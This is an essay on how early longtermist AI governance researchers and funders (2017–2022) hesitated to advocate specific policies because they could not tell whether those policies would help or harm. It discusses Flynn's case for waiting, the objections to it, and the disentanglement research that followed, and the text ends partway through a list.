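# Caution about acting under sign uncertainty in early longtermist AI governance (2017–2022), and why it weakened

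## Sign uncertainty and the people who faced it

AI governance is the work of shaping the laws, norms, policies and institutions that affect how people develop and use artificial intelligence. From about 2017 to 2022, a small group of researchers and funders worked on it out of concern for the long-term future. Most of them were wary of campaigning for particular policies because they thought they could rarely tell whether a policy would make the eventual outcome better or worse. This difficulty, called sign uncertainty, influenced what the group studied, which careers it recommended and how it spent tens of millions of dollars. Their caution began to weaken in 2023.

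### What sign uncertainty is

Sign uncertainty is doubt about whether an action would do good or harm, where "sign" means the plus or minus in front of a number. For example, a mother whose son is bullied at school might consider phoning the bully's parents so that they will tell him off. They may refuse, so she has a doubt about tractability, which is whether she can get the bully told off at all. If they agree, the effect may last a week or several years, so she also has a doubt about size. Her doubt about sign is that the bully, once told off, may take revenge on her son and leave him worse off than if the call had failed.

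An intermediate goal is a state of affairs that someone pursues because they expect it to improve the final outcome. In AI governance, one example is a law that requires AI developers to hold a licence. Leaving costs aside, the expected benefit of pursuing such a goal is roughly p × v, where p is the probability that the effort achieves the goal and v is the value of achieving it. Low tractability means that p is small, and uncertainty about size means that v could be a small or large positive number. In either case, the worst result is wasted effort. Under sign uncertainty, v could be negative, and a campaign that was more likely to succeed would then do more expected harm.

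Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, drew this distinction for AI policy in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020). One of his examples was tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe, which might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, or might raise it by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. He and his colleagues did not know which effect the regulation would have, and whether it could be passed was a separate question.

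The group looked instead for robustly good goals, which could be expected to do more good than harm across most plausible scenarios and most views of the problem. They based their idea of good on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. A longtermist judges a licensing law mainly by its effect on the prospects of later generations, and only secondarily by its effect on the people who live under it in its first years.

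The outcome that mattered most to them was that of transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined this for Open Philanthropy, which he then led, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a greater one. He added some more specific tests, any one of which would probably be enough:

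- AI systems can do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition.
- AI systems can do, unaided and at a similar cost to human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs or most of its wages in 2016.
- An AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons becomes the main driver of the transition itself.

A system could pass without being conscious, and while lacking many abilities that people have.

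### Crucial considerations

Worry about sign uncertainty predates work on AI policy, and much of it goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In July 2014 he spoke in Oxford at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The transcript, Bostrom (2014), *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, begins with a hiker in a forest who is fine-tuning his bearing and deciding how much drinking water to pour away. He then notices that the magnet in his compass has come loose, so the needle could be pointing anywhere and his careful corrections are worthless.

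A crucial consideration is a discovery of that kind: a fact or argument that, once noticed, overturns a plan where an ordinary one would only adjust it. In the language of expected value, it radically changes the value of pursuing some high-level subgoal. Several can follow one another, each reversing the last, and Bostrom called such a sequence a deliberation ladder. His main example was whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules:

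1. Fund it, because it promises better medicine, manufacturing and energy.
2. Don't, because states or terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction.
3. Fund it after all, because someone will develop it anyway and responsible people had better get there first.
4. Don't, because the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only shorten the time left to prepare.
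5. Fund it at once, because nobody prepares seriously until a large project is under way, and a project that starts early takes longer to finish.
6. Oppose it, because it would be safer to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in almost every field) first. Superintelligence could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could not do the same in return.
7. Don't oppose it, because that would antagonise the scientists whose help any safety measure would need.

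Bostrom saw no reason to think that these were the last considerations that could reverse the conclusion. He suggested that such reversals are less common in private life, where billions of people have tried to live well and seen the results. Nobody has comparable experience of steering a civilisation over millions of years.

He therefore proposed that people try to settle the sign of a few broad quantities, meaning whether we want more or less of each, before asking how to influence them. He tentatively concluded, for example, that progress in computer hardware should be slower and that growth of the effective altruism movement looked "robustly good". He could not say whether we want more or less economic growth. Small acts raised the same problem. A secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list saves everybody time, but the main effect might be to bring AI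 a little closer, in which case the secretary may have done harm.

Bostrom had "no crisp answer" about what to do in the meantime, but he offered some things to try. These included avoiding hasty action, especially if it was irreversible, funding more analysis, and building society's capacity to think such questions through rather than pursuing very specific goals. He also advised against completely changing position with each new argument, since another might follow.

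### The field around 2017

Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005. It was still small a decade later, when GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put its annual budget at about $1 million and gave the same figure for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the technical side of AI risk. Within FHI, a group under Allan Dafoe studied the politics of AI. It became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and GovAI's *About us* listed "mapping crucial considerations" among its tasks. Dafoe wrote a first draft of the group's research agenda in July 2017 and published the agenda in August 2018. GovAI's annual report for 2018 still described the field as "in its infancy". FHI closed in 2024 after what The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* described as bureaucratic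 hurdles, but GovAI continues.

Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which began funding AI safety work in 2015. It started as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). On 18 November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving (2025), by which time it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion across all causes.

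The Long-Term Future Fund worked on a smaller scale, using money from many donors to make grants to individuals and small projects. 80,000 Hours advised people on how to do good with their careers and published a guide to entering AI policy. The newcomer was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Open Philanthropy launched it in January 2019 with $55 million over five years. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* called this sum large by the funder's standards. CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. CSET later grew to more than 50 full-time staff, with over $100 million in funding for 2019 to 2025.

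CSET hired widely from government and universities, and most of its staff may not have been longtermists. There were few longtermists anywhere. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser (2021) guessed that a few thousand people in the world would call themselves primarily longtermist, and compared this with about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters in the United States. Only a fraction of those few thousand had the skills and interest to work on AI governance.

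People in this small group often worked at the same organisations. Carrick Flynn joined FHI as an office manager on a three-week contract, then managed its AI strategy programme, became GovAI's founding assistant director and later held a fellowship at CSET (Brookings, *Carrick Flynn*). In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), which set out the case for waiting, he thanked twelve people for comments on drafts, including Dafoe, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser. Helen Toner advised on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, studied the Chinese AI industry in Beijing as a GovAI affiliate, and then joined CSET's founding team. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, work at GovAI and career advice. The Long-Term Future Fund also supported a GovAI researcher, with $231,608 for two years of surveys on AI governance and forecasting (ARM Fund, *Grants*). Advisers, funders and researchers were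 therefore often colleagues or former colleagues, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be.

### What AI could do, and what they expected

The AI systems of 2017 were good at particular tasks. According to Karnofsky's survey of recent progress, the best program's error rate on a standard image recognition test fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained human. Speech recognition had improved about as fast. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. But no system could yet write a competent essay or a working piece of software. Researchers introduced the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

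In May 2016, Karnofsky estimated that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. He considered this estimate moderately robust, but was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. Surveys of AI researchers supported his estimate, but he gave them limited weight because he thought most respondents had answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three young researchers who were his friends, Dario Amodei (now head of the AI company Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and a few others had listed the main unsolved problems in AI. The list was not obviously long, and none of the problems clearly required decades of trial and error.

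This was an unusual position for a large funder. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the estimate "felt very bold at the time", though by 2025 it seemed accurate or even conservative to them. The estimate also allowed for a long wait. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than a century away. By 2021 Muehlhauser was thinking in terms of an "AI crunch time", a period in which people would make the decisions that mattered most. If it came before 2100, he expected it to begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years.

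### The stance and the eight cases

Karnofsky warned in 2016 that "it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good" in this field, for instance by stirring up alarmed press coverage that led to premature regulation. Five years later, the career guide *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* still told newcomers to spend their first few years learning, meeting people and doing research "rather than pushing for a specific proposal". People who held this view might have argued that they knew of very few AI policies they could expect to do more good than harm in the long run. Because early laws and campaigns are hard to reverse, they might have added, acting early and getting it wrong could do more harm than acting late. Until research had made things clearer, they thought most people in the field should study, train and build careers and institutions, and hold back from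 policy advocacy, which means trying to get a specific law, rule or commitment adopted.

Eight cases show how this worked out. The first two are Flynn's 2017 essay and the research programme that he hoped would end the wait. The next two concern funders: Open Philanthropy's choice of grants, and the higher bar that the Long-Term Future Fund set for policy projects. The fifth is the American controls on exports of advanced computer chips, which governments did enact, and the sixth is the question of whether to slow AI development, on which the group never agreed. The last two, from the period of change, are the twelve policy ideas that Muehlhauser put forward in 2023 and the campaign of the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied in Washington for binding rules.

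## Carrick Flynn's 2017 case for waiting

On 27 September 2017 Carrick Flynn posted *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* on the Effective Altruism Forum. As FHI's main recruiter for over a year, he had met many talented people who wanted to help with AI policy, but he thought most of them could not yet do so directly. He explained why in the post and described how they could prepare. The post was partly a recruitment notice, since applications for research positions at FHI closed two days later, but it is also the clearest statement of the case for waiting.

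### The argument

Flynn did not number his steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The big strategic questions about advanced AI are entangled. Nobody has defined them well, and most lie outside any established field of research.
2. Until researchers make those questions clearer, nobody can tell whether most AI policies would do good or harm.
3. Early policy choices are hard to reverse, so an early mistake could last.
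4. Research can make the questions clearer, and there will still be time to act when it does.
5. Therefore, apart from a few safe recommendations, people should hold off from proposing policies. Meanwhile they should build the skills and positions that will let them act quickly.

The entangled questions included how arms races develop, how openly researchers should publish, and whether one actor or many will end up in control of advanced AI. Flynn coined the term "disentanglement research" for the work of clarifying concepts and questions in a field at this early stage. He called the term "squishy" and admitted that he had tried the work himself and failed. His model was Bostrom, whose writing he compared to a great novel because he could see that it was good without knowing how to produce it. Few people seemed to have the talent, and the only sign of it he trusted was a record of having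 done such work.

Flynn expected disentanglement to produce questions that ordinary researchers could study. Their answers would give the field a strategic direction, and policy recommendations would follow. One person who succeeded at disentanglement could therefore create work for dozens or hundreds of others.

Ben Garfinkel, who commented on the draft, gave an example of how this research bears on the sign of a policy. Advanced AI might arrive through steady improvement, as industrial technology did, or through a sudden jump from roughly the systems of 2017 to systems better than people at nearly everything. He thought it would most likely look like neither. With a good list of such scenarios, researchers could say that a policy would help in A and B but not in C. They had no such list, and terms like "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can) were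 too vague to build one from.

Flynn then named some policy questions that he thought nobody could answer yet. Should intellectual property law for machine learning be tighter or looser? Should there be a national AI lab? Should governments spend more on AI research? How should they regulate lethal autonomous weapons? Should developers have to pay for harm from accidents even if they were not negligent (strict liability)? He did not give the arguments on each side. More research funding, for example, might pay for safety work, or it might bring powerful systems sooner, before anyone knows how to control them.

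Flynn gave little evidence that early choices last. He observed that it is difficult to pass the exact opposite of a law that people have recently lobbied for and won, and that "it is much easier to start an arms race than to stop it". Both remarks are plausible, but he gave no historical cases and did not ask how often governments amend or repeal their early laws on a new technology.

Flynn wanted people to use the wait to get into position, because he thought there might be only a brief period in which a large number of them would have to act at short notice. He recommended graduate school, internships and jobs in government, above all in the US federal government, even where the chance of reaching an influential post was low. He also wanted people who knew Chinese politics, international relations, forecasting or law, and people who could run organisations. FHI alone had to fill four operations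 jobs within months.

Jade Leung, another reviewer, noticed that Flynn's terms left out the work of comparing the legal and institutional means by which a strategy might succeed. This work falls between strategy research, which he defined as asking what humanity should aim for, and policy implementation, which covers lobbying, negotiation and the like. The gap matters because he said that much concrete policy research, as well as implementation, had to wait. If nobody studied these means in the meantime, the people he wanted in government might reach the narrow window with influence but no worked-out proposals.

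### Exceptions and reversed judgements

Flynn thought governments could safely follow three recommendations right away: fund safety research, commit to a common good principle (roughly, that advanced AI should benefit everyone), and avoid arms races. He tentatively added a fourth, to fund joint research projects between governments. These projects would be based in relatively neutral countries, have open membership, and be strongly committed to the common good principle.

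Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher at FHI, doubted the fourth. He wrote that large new projects might create new ways for information to leak and might politicise the issue too much. Governments could instead give money and computer hardware to existing developers that opened themselves to inspection, though that would have drawbacks too. He thought detailed proposals of any kind were unlikely to be robust so early. Everyone "knew" that arms races were probably bad, but nobody knew which of the many ways to try to avoid one was best.

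Flynn's objection applies to more than the joint projects. Apart from funding safety research, his recommendations are aims, and a minister who accepted them would still not know what to put in a bill. People can be fairly sure that an aim, such as avoiding an arms race, is good while remaining unsure whether any specific means to it would do more good than harm.

In another endnote, Flynn explained why he distrusted ordinary political judgement in this area. He had heard thoughtful people make at least minimally plausible arguments that each of these might be bad:

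- openness
- antitrust law and competition
- government regulation
- campaigning against lethal autonomous weapons
- drawing wide attention to the problems of AI

Flynn had also heard arguments that invasive surveillance, greater corporate concentration and weaker cybersecurity might be good. He did not give the reasoning, though some of it is easy to guess. Competition might push companies to cut corners on safety, and surveillance might catch someone building a dangerous system in secret. He stressed that the arguments were weak and exploratory, that nobody held them firmly, and that he found them all very counter-intuitive.

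These are small examples of Bostrom's crucial considerations, and they help explain why the group was nervous. But a weak argument that a policy might backfire should usually lower confidence in it only a little. Someone who is 90% sure that strong cybersecurity is good might drop to 85% after hearing such an argument. The sign is still fairly clear at 85%, unless the possible harm is much larger than the possible benefit. Flynn gave no probabilities, so a reader cannot tell how many of these ordinary judgements he considered open.

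### What waiting is worth

Flynn's readers had already met the idea that irreversible steps call for extra caution. Six months earlier, Schubert and Garfinkel had developed it for the effective altruism movement in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017). They defined the option value of a choice as the expected value of having that choice available, and the reversibility of a move from state A to state B as 1 divided by the direct cost of getting back to A. Dyeing a white cloth black takes much less work than making a black cloth white again, so the owner of the white cloth has more options. These options are worth something even if she never uses them.

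Some invented numbers show how this applies to a policy. Suppose that a strict liability law is equally likely to improve the future by 10 units or to worsen it by 8. Passing it now has an expected value of (0.5 × 10) − (0.5 × 8) = 1. But if a few years of research would reveal whether the law is good or bad, the group could wait and support it only if it turned out to be good, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Waiting is then better, even though passing the law now has a positive expected value.

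This result depends on the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row after the first changes the original case.

| Assumption | Value of acting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Research reveals the sign, and the law is permanent | 1 | 5 |
| Research reveals nothing | 1 | 1 |
| There is only a 20% chance that the law can still pass later | 1 | 1 |
| Legislators can repeal a bad law at a total cost of 2 | 4 | 5 |
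| During the wait, other people pass laws that do 4 units of harm, which acting now would have prevented | 1 | 1 |
| Only experience of the law reveals its sign, and repeal costs 2 | 4 | 4, but later |

Schubert and Garfinkel acknowledged some of these limits. They wrote that reversibility has no value if there is no way to learn more about which strategy is better, and that option value may matter little if the best opportunities are fleeting. They also suggested testing a strategy on a small scale instead of studying it, an option Flynn did not discuss for policy.

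The forum user MichaelA (2023) noted years later, in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, that the argument has two parts. The first is that the action is irreversible, and the second is that people who don't act now can still act later. Flynn argued for the first and mostly assumed the second, which several of his readers attacked.

### Objections in the comments

The most thorough reply came from someone who claimed an "inside vantage point" on policymaking. This was apparently the forum user klevanoff, because another commenter credited klevanoff with one of the reply's main points. klevanoff praised the essay and accepted that early mistakes can be hard to correct, but thought the group should increasingly question its consensus around inaction.

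One of klevanoff's reasons was that research might never settle the matter, because AI strategy is full of "wicked problems", a planning theory term for problems with no agreed definition and no clear test of success. Confidence in most recommendations would therefore stay fairly low however long people studied them, and at some point further research would not be worth the effort. Another reader asked whether it was reasonable to expect the bottleneck to clear, and whether policy goals would be clear enough even if it did. If these readers were right, waiting for overall clarity could mean waiting indefinitely. Flynn had also not said how much clarity would be enough to end the wait.

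klevanoff also argued that delay has costs of its own. Some are direct, such as the lives lost before cities adopted sanitary standards. Others come from what everyone else does in the meantime. China had published a national AI strategy that summer, Vladimir Putin had spoken that month about AI's strategic importance, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was hiring for an AI programme. Most of the people who were moving into the area cared less than the longtermists did about rigour and welfare. If the longtermists stayed out, the result would be "less considered policy" and not an absence of policy.

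Flynn's point about path dependence can also be used against his case for waiting. People who gain influence early tend to keep it, so a group that makes no recommendations may later be ignored. Early movers also frame the debate. Policymakers who first hear about AI as a safety problem may come to think about it differently from those who first hear about it as a source of military advantage. A reader interested in Flynn's joint research projects also argued that if arms races are easier to start than to stop, early agreements between governments are among the few tools that could prevent one. The reader concluded only that the idea deserved urgent research.

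I think the objection about other people's laws is the most damaging of these, because it changes what a policy should be compared with. Flynn asked whether a policy would be better than leaving things as they were. If governments are going to legislate anyway, the group only has to judge whether its proposal is better than the one that would otherwise pass. People who can't say whether strict liability is good for the next thousand years may still be able to tell that one liability bill is more carefully drafted than another.

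But influence is useful only to people who know what to do with it. klevanoff thought that introducing policymakers to AI in terms of safety was probably quite positive, but Flynn listed drawing wide attention to AI's problems among the things that might be bad.

Several readers wanted to learn by acting. klevanoff argued that if some mistakes are hard to foresee, it is better to make the reversible ones early, while the consequences are small. Since nobody could be sure which mistakes were reversible, klevanoff suggested research on path dependence in policymaking. The reader who doubted that the bottleneck would clear compared foreseeing every pitfall of a policy to foreseeing every pitfall of an AI system's design, but noted that people have a better chance of correcting a policy. That reader proposed to "start iterating and create feedback loops", and warned that the time for effective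 action in some areas might be as short as one to five years.

Longtermists can learn only so much from this kind of feedback. A few years of a liability law would show whether developers became more careful or moved abroad, but not how the law affected the arrival of transformative AI, which might be decades away. Iteration can therefore correct errors about a law's early effects without settling whether those effects are good in the long run. But early effects are still evidence, and Flynn's plan offered no way to collect it.

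Other readers questioned the research that was meant to end the wait. One searched the FHI and Machine Intelligence Research Institute websites for "disentanglement", found nothing, and asked for three examples and a list of open questions. An answer elsewhere in the thread cited good analytic philosophy, Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear strategy and Ronald Coase's work in economics.

A reader with experience of the medical establishment made a deeper criticism. AI strategy depends on governments, companies and academic communities, and people may understand these better by working in them than by theorising about them. If ten clever effective altruists drew up hypotheses about medicine, the reader wrote, they would roughly speaking "hallucinate some nonsense" that an experienced insider could refute in minutes. Like Flynn, the reader still wanted people to enter influential institutions,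 but expected them to learn things there that theorists could not tell them.

### How wide the consensus was

Flynn wrote that there was "a wide consensus in the community" against acting or proposing concrete policy prematurely. He was in a good position to know what his colleagues thought, since Dafoe, Karnofsky, Muehlhauser, Brundage, Garfinkel, Leung, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Roxanne Heston, Kathryn Mecrow, Michael Page, Tanya Singh and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had commented on his drafts.

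Flynn warned readers not to treat any of them as endorsing the essay. In the endnotes he reported some of their disagreements: a few questioned how central disentanglement was, one disliked his sample of important questions, and one thought his list of robust recommendations might be controversial. He reported no objection to waiting itself, but this is weak evidence that they agreed with it, since he covered only some of the disagreements. klevanoff's reply is better evidence of agreement, because klevanoff opposed the consensus but assumed it existed.

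The career guide that Flynn recommended to his readers partly supports his case. In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which 80,000 Hours published that June, Brundage (2017) ranked research above advocacy "given the limited set of good proposals currently available to promote". He expected that putting long-term AI policy into practice would not become especially critical for years. He also warned that people could accidentally do more harm than good. They might make an arms race more likely by telling governments that AI would give them an advantage over rivals, or discredit the field with poor or sensational work.

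But Brundage put more weight on urgency. He wanted answers soon because solutions could take a long time to implement, because AI might advance suddenly, and because some questions are easier to handle before people's views and interests become fixed. The last reason is also about path dependence, but here it supports starting early. He also thought that anyone who wanted to understand policymaking should work in or near a government or company, since much of the relevant knowledge is not in books. Flynn, Dafoe and Page had all given feedback on Brundage's guide, so the two texts are not independent.

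Schubert and Garfinkel offer less support than their title suggests. Their examples were decisions for the effective altruism movement, such as whether to ally with a political party, grow large, or relax its standards of honesty. They did not discuss AI policy, and they said that a large enough expected benefit can outweigh concerns about reversibility.

Concern about the unilateralist's curse may have made the consensus stronger. This concept, from Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes a problem that arises when any one member of a group can act for all of them, as when a single guest gives away a surprise party. The larger the group, the more likely somebody will act, whether or not it is a good idea. The suggested remedy is to talk to the others first or defer to them. An effective altruist who privately favoured an AI policy in 2017 therefore had a reason to keep quiet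 if colleagues disagreed, and such silence can make agreement look wider than it is.

The consensus was also limited to the group. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had been active since at least 2013, and Brundage listed it among the places where his readers might work on short-term policy.

### "No longer endorsed"

About three years after the essay appeared, a reader asked Flynn for an update on disentanglement and the chances of finding work in AI strategy and policy. The thread contains no reply. Muehlhauser still linked to the essay in July 2021, in his personal take on the field.

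*Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* is now marked "(No longer endorsed)" at the top, with no reason or date given. Flynn wrote in 2017 that he would not be surprised if his views changed. His later career does not show clearly what changed. His work on chip export controls meant backing a specific policy, but his 2022 run for Congress was the kind of long shot at federal office that the essay recommended. He may have given up the argument for waiting, or he may only have thought that career advice from 2017 was out of date.

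## Disentanglement research and what it produced

Flynn's case for waiting relied on research that would eventually make it unnecessary to wait. He coined the term "disentanglement research" for a single post, but others adopted it, and the EA Forum topic page *Disentanglement research* repeats his definition. Between 2018 and 2022, people in or near his group produced a research agenda, a philosophical paper, two essays defending such research and two maps of the field, none of which argued for a specific law.

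### From vague questions to recommendations

Flynn expected the work to turn vague questions into clear concepts, then into questions that ordinary researchers could study, and finally into policy recommendations. But he could not explain how to do the first part. His best advice in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* was to read around, find a topic and "do magic". He therefore asked Jade Leung what a useful result would look like, and she suggested three:

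- a model of one part of AI strategy, with its components, the variables that matter and the links between them
- an analysis of the pressures on a few of the actors and how these interact
- a breakdown of a possible future into hypotheses that do not overlap and that together cover every case

Ben Garfinkel wanted something like the last of these for the development of AI as a whole. Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler had each argued for a different picture of how advanced AI would arrive, but had struggled to explain to one another exactly what they meant. Garfinkel also asked how near-term issues, such as autonomous weapons, relate to long-term ones, and whether researchers could study the two separately. If they can't, nobody can judge a treaty on autonomous weapons by its early effects alone.

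Some of Flynn's reviewers doubted that disentanglement research was so central. They disagreed about how many well-defined questions the field already had, and how much the answers would advance it. If there were many such questions, ordinary researchers could start on them at once.

### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering a law requiring AI developers to publish the methods behind their most capable systems. The vague question is whether openness is good. A researcher might begin with three scenarios: gradual progress, a sudden jump, and many developers. But these overlap, because gradual progress could also involve many developers, so she redefines them as shown in the table. The effects and signs in the table are invented.

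| Scenario | Main effect of the law | Sign | What researchers would have to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual progress by a few developers | Outside experts find faults while the systems are still weak | + | Whether outsiders find faults that developers miss |
| A sudden jump by one developer | Careless rivals copy the breakthrough before anyone knows how to control it | − | How fast rivals could copy it, and whether the government could suspend the law in time |
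| Gradual progress by many developers | Both criminals and the people defending against them learn more | ? | Which side gains more |

They would also have to learn how likely each scenario is. Say the law is worth 3 units in the first scenario, −12 in the second, and either 2 or −2 in the third, which has a 20% chance. If s is the chance of a sudden jump, the law's expected value is 3 × (0.8 − s) − 12s ± 0.4, or 2.4 ± 0.4 − 15s. This is positive if s is below about 13% and negative if s is above about 19%. The question mark in the last row affects the sign only if s is between those two figures.

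The researchers can recommend or oppose this law without knowing the whole strategic picture. They mainly need decent estimates of the chance of a sudden jump and of how much harm the law would do if one happened. Both are hard to get. If the harm were 30 units instead of 12, the two thresholds would fall to about 6% and 8%. If forecasters can't tell a 5% chance from a 20% chance, the researchers can't use the table to choose a recommendation.

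### The agenda and the desiderata

The possibility of a sudden jump was also the first open issue in Dafoe (2018), *AI Governance*, his research agenda for GovAI. He noted that if AI improved abruptly across most tasks, much of his proposed work on which abilities would arrive first would be unproductive, since most of them would arrive together.

Dafoe listed several ways this could happen. One is that progress depends on several inputs and is limited by the scarcest, which he wrote as MIN(X, Y, Z). For example, X could be computing power, Y data and Z the quality of the algorithms. If X and Y are 1 but Z is 0, progress is 0, and when Z rises to 1, progress jumps to 1. He called an input that is plentiful while others are scarce an "overhang".

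Dafoe compared the agenda's three parts to the problem of building a city. The technical landscape corresponds to the price and strength of steel, AI politics to the competing aims of developers, residents and businesses, and ideal governance to the master plan. An earlier draft, which Flynn had quoted, included a fourth part on crafting the actual policies, but Dafoe did not keep it as a separate part in the published version.

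He also named four sources of catastrophe: lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman AI that does not share human values, and competition that slowly forces everyone to give up what they care about. This list helps explain why the sign of a policy's effect is hard to settle, because a policy can reduce one danger and increase another. For example, giving a single government control of all advanced AI might end a race between companies but make tyranny easier.

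The agenda gave newcomers a common vocabulary and a long list of questions, but Dafoe deliberately gave no strong advice on which to answer first. He suggested criteria such as importance and tractability, then told readers that the simplest rule was perhaps to pick the questions that most grabbed them "and start furiously working". This is reasonable advice for building an academic field, where people do better work on what interests them, but it is less suited to Flynn's purpose of finding the few answers that would let policy work begin.

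In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, first written in 2016, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) dealt with a different obstacle, which is that people want different things from policy. They asked how the prospect of superintelligence should change any political outlook, rather than defending one. For example, if someone gives economic equality a weight of X today, the weight should become f<sub>Y</sub>(X) in the special circumstances Y that superintelligence would bring. The function f might add the same amount for everybody or redefine which kinds of equality matter. They called this a "vector field" approach because it gives each starting position a direction in which to move. It works only if those directions follow some pattern, since f would otherwise be just a lookup table with a separate answer for every ideology.

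They found enough of a pattern to draw up a list of desiderata, or qualities that a good policy should have, under the headings of efficiency, allocation, population and process. One was to avoid catastrophic failures of global coordination. They mentioned two quite different ways to do this, and someone who accepts the desideratum still has to choose between them. Governments could gradually strengthen international institutions, or they could favour a path that gives one actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if necessary.

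Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged that concrete policy options would need further work. Their method also addresses disagreement about values, while the group's sign uncertainty was mostly about consequences. Two longtermists who want the same future may still disagree about whether a publication law would make it more likely.

### Two defences of the research

In June 2019 Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson argued for more of this work in *A case for strategy research*, which also gave the reasons for founding Convergence, an organisation that would do such research. They ordered research by how directly it guides action. Values research is about what to want, strategy research is about how best to achieve a high-level goal, and tactics research is about how to carry out the resulting plan. For example, reducing competition over advanced AI might be part of a strategy, and how to build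 trust between the American and Chinese governments would then be a tactical question.

They expected progress in each kind of research to follow an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first because the problems are messy and nobody has agreed on the concepts, which is when a field needs disentanglement. It speeds up as each result suggests new questions, then slows once researchers have answered the large questions or found them intractable. They thought strategy research on existential risk was still near the start of its curve and should therefore get most of the additional effort.

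This may be right, but it is hard to test. Early progress would look slow whether or not it later sped up, and Rozendal and colleagues gave no date by which it should. A commenter called Max was more pessimistic. He thought researchers had already found almost all the crucial considerations that this approach could reliably uncover, though many more probably existed. He told Rozendal and colleagues that they could prove him wrong by delivering valuable strategy research within the next few years.

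Rozendal and colleagues also thought strategy research could do harm, though they considered this less likely than with direct action, because general recommendations leave more time for someone to spot a mistake. One risk was that researchers could overstate the uncertainty and so hold back careful people while less careful people took the lead. Flynn's critics had made much the same complaint about waiting. Rozendal and colleagues accepted that when others were about to make a hard-to-reverse mistake, it might be right to step in and limit the damage, even if it would have been better for nobody to act early.

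Dafoe (2020) offered a different defence in *AI Governance*, an essay on how research in this field does good. He thought most of the value of AI governance research, perhaps 80%, came from building the field. Doing the research trained people, gave them credibility, and connected them with experts elsewhere, so they would be ready to advise when important decisions came. He thought what he called the product model missed this value, because it treats research as valuable for the written answers it produces to important questions, as vaccine research produces a vaccine.

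On Dafoe's view, research can be worth funding even if it never produces a policy recommendation. That may be true, but it makes failure harder to notice. A few years without recommendations would be a bad sign under Flynn's plan, but might count as a success under Dafoe's if enough capable people had entered the field. As the head of a research centre, Dafoe also had an interest in this view.

Besides superintelligence, Dafoe's essay described two scenarios, an "ecology" of many AI systems and services and a world in which AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. He thought the field should prepare for all three. If superintelligence emerged suddenly and soon, the best plan would be to help the few groups most likely to build it. In the other two scenarios, the danger would be spread more widely, and the field would need to work with many more experts and institutions.

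### Muehlhauser's verdict in 2021

In July 2021 Muehlhauser assessed the results in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*. He was looking for strategic clarity, meaning enough knowledge of how AI will develop, and what affects the outcome, to tell which intermediate goals are worth pursuing. Several people, including him, had worked on this for years, but he wrote that "it's not clear we have much better strategic clarity or consensus" than a few years earlier. The lack of clarity was one of three bottlenecks in his grantmaking.

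He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with the field's veterans, who disagreed even on basic questions, such as the most likely ways for AI to cause a catastrophe. He thought there might be less consensus than before, partly because there were more veterans and so more views. He expected some disagreement in any area that depends on long-range forecasts, but he had the impression that people who worked on pandemics for similar reasons had found it easier to agree.

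I give this verdict a good deal of weight, because Muehlhauser had money to spend and strong reason to want the research to succeed. But consensus is an imperfect measure of progress, because good research sometimes reduces agreement by showing that a question is harder than people thought.

He did think some recent work had added a little clarity. He listed the research since 2015 that he had found especially informative:

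- studies by OpenAI of how AI systems improve with more computing power and data, and reports by Open Philanthropy on when transformative AI might arrive and how it could affect economic growth
- CSET's work on the supply chain for computer chips
- Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, which describes a society where software copies of human minds do most of the work

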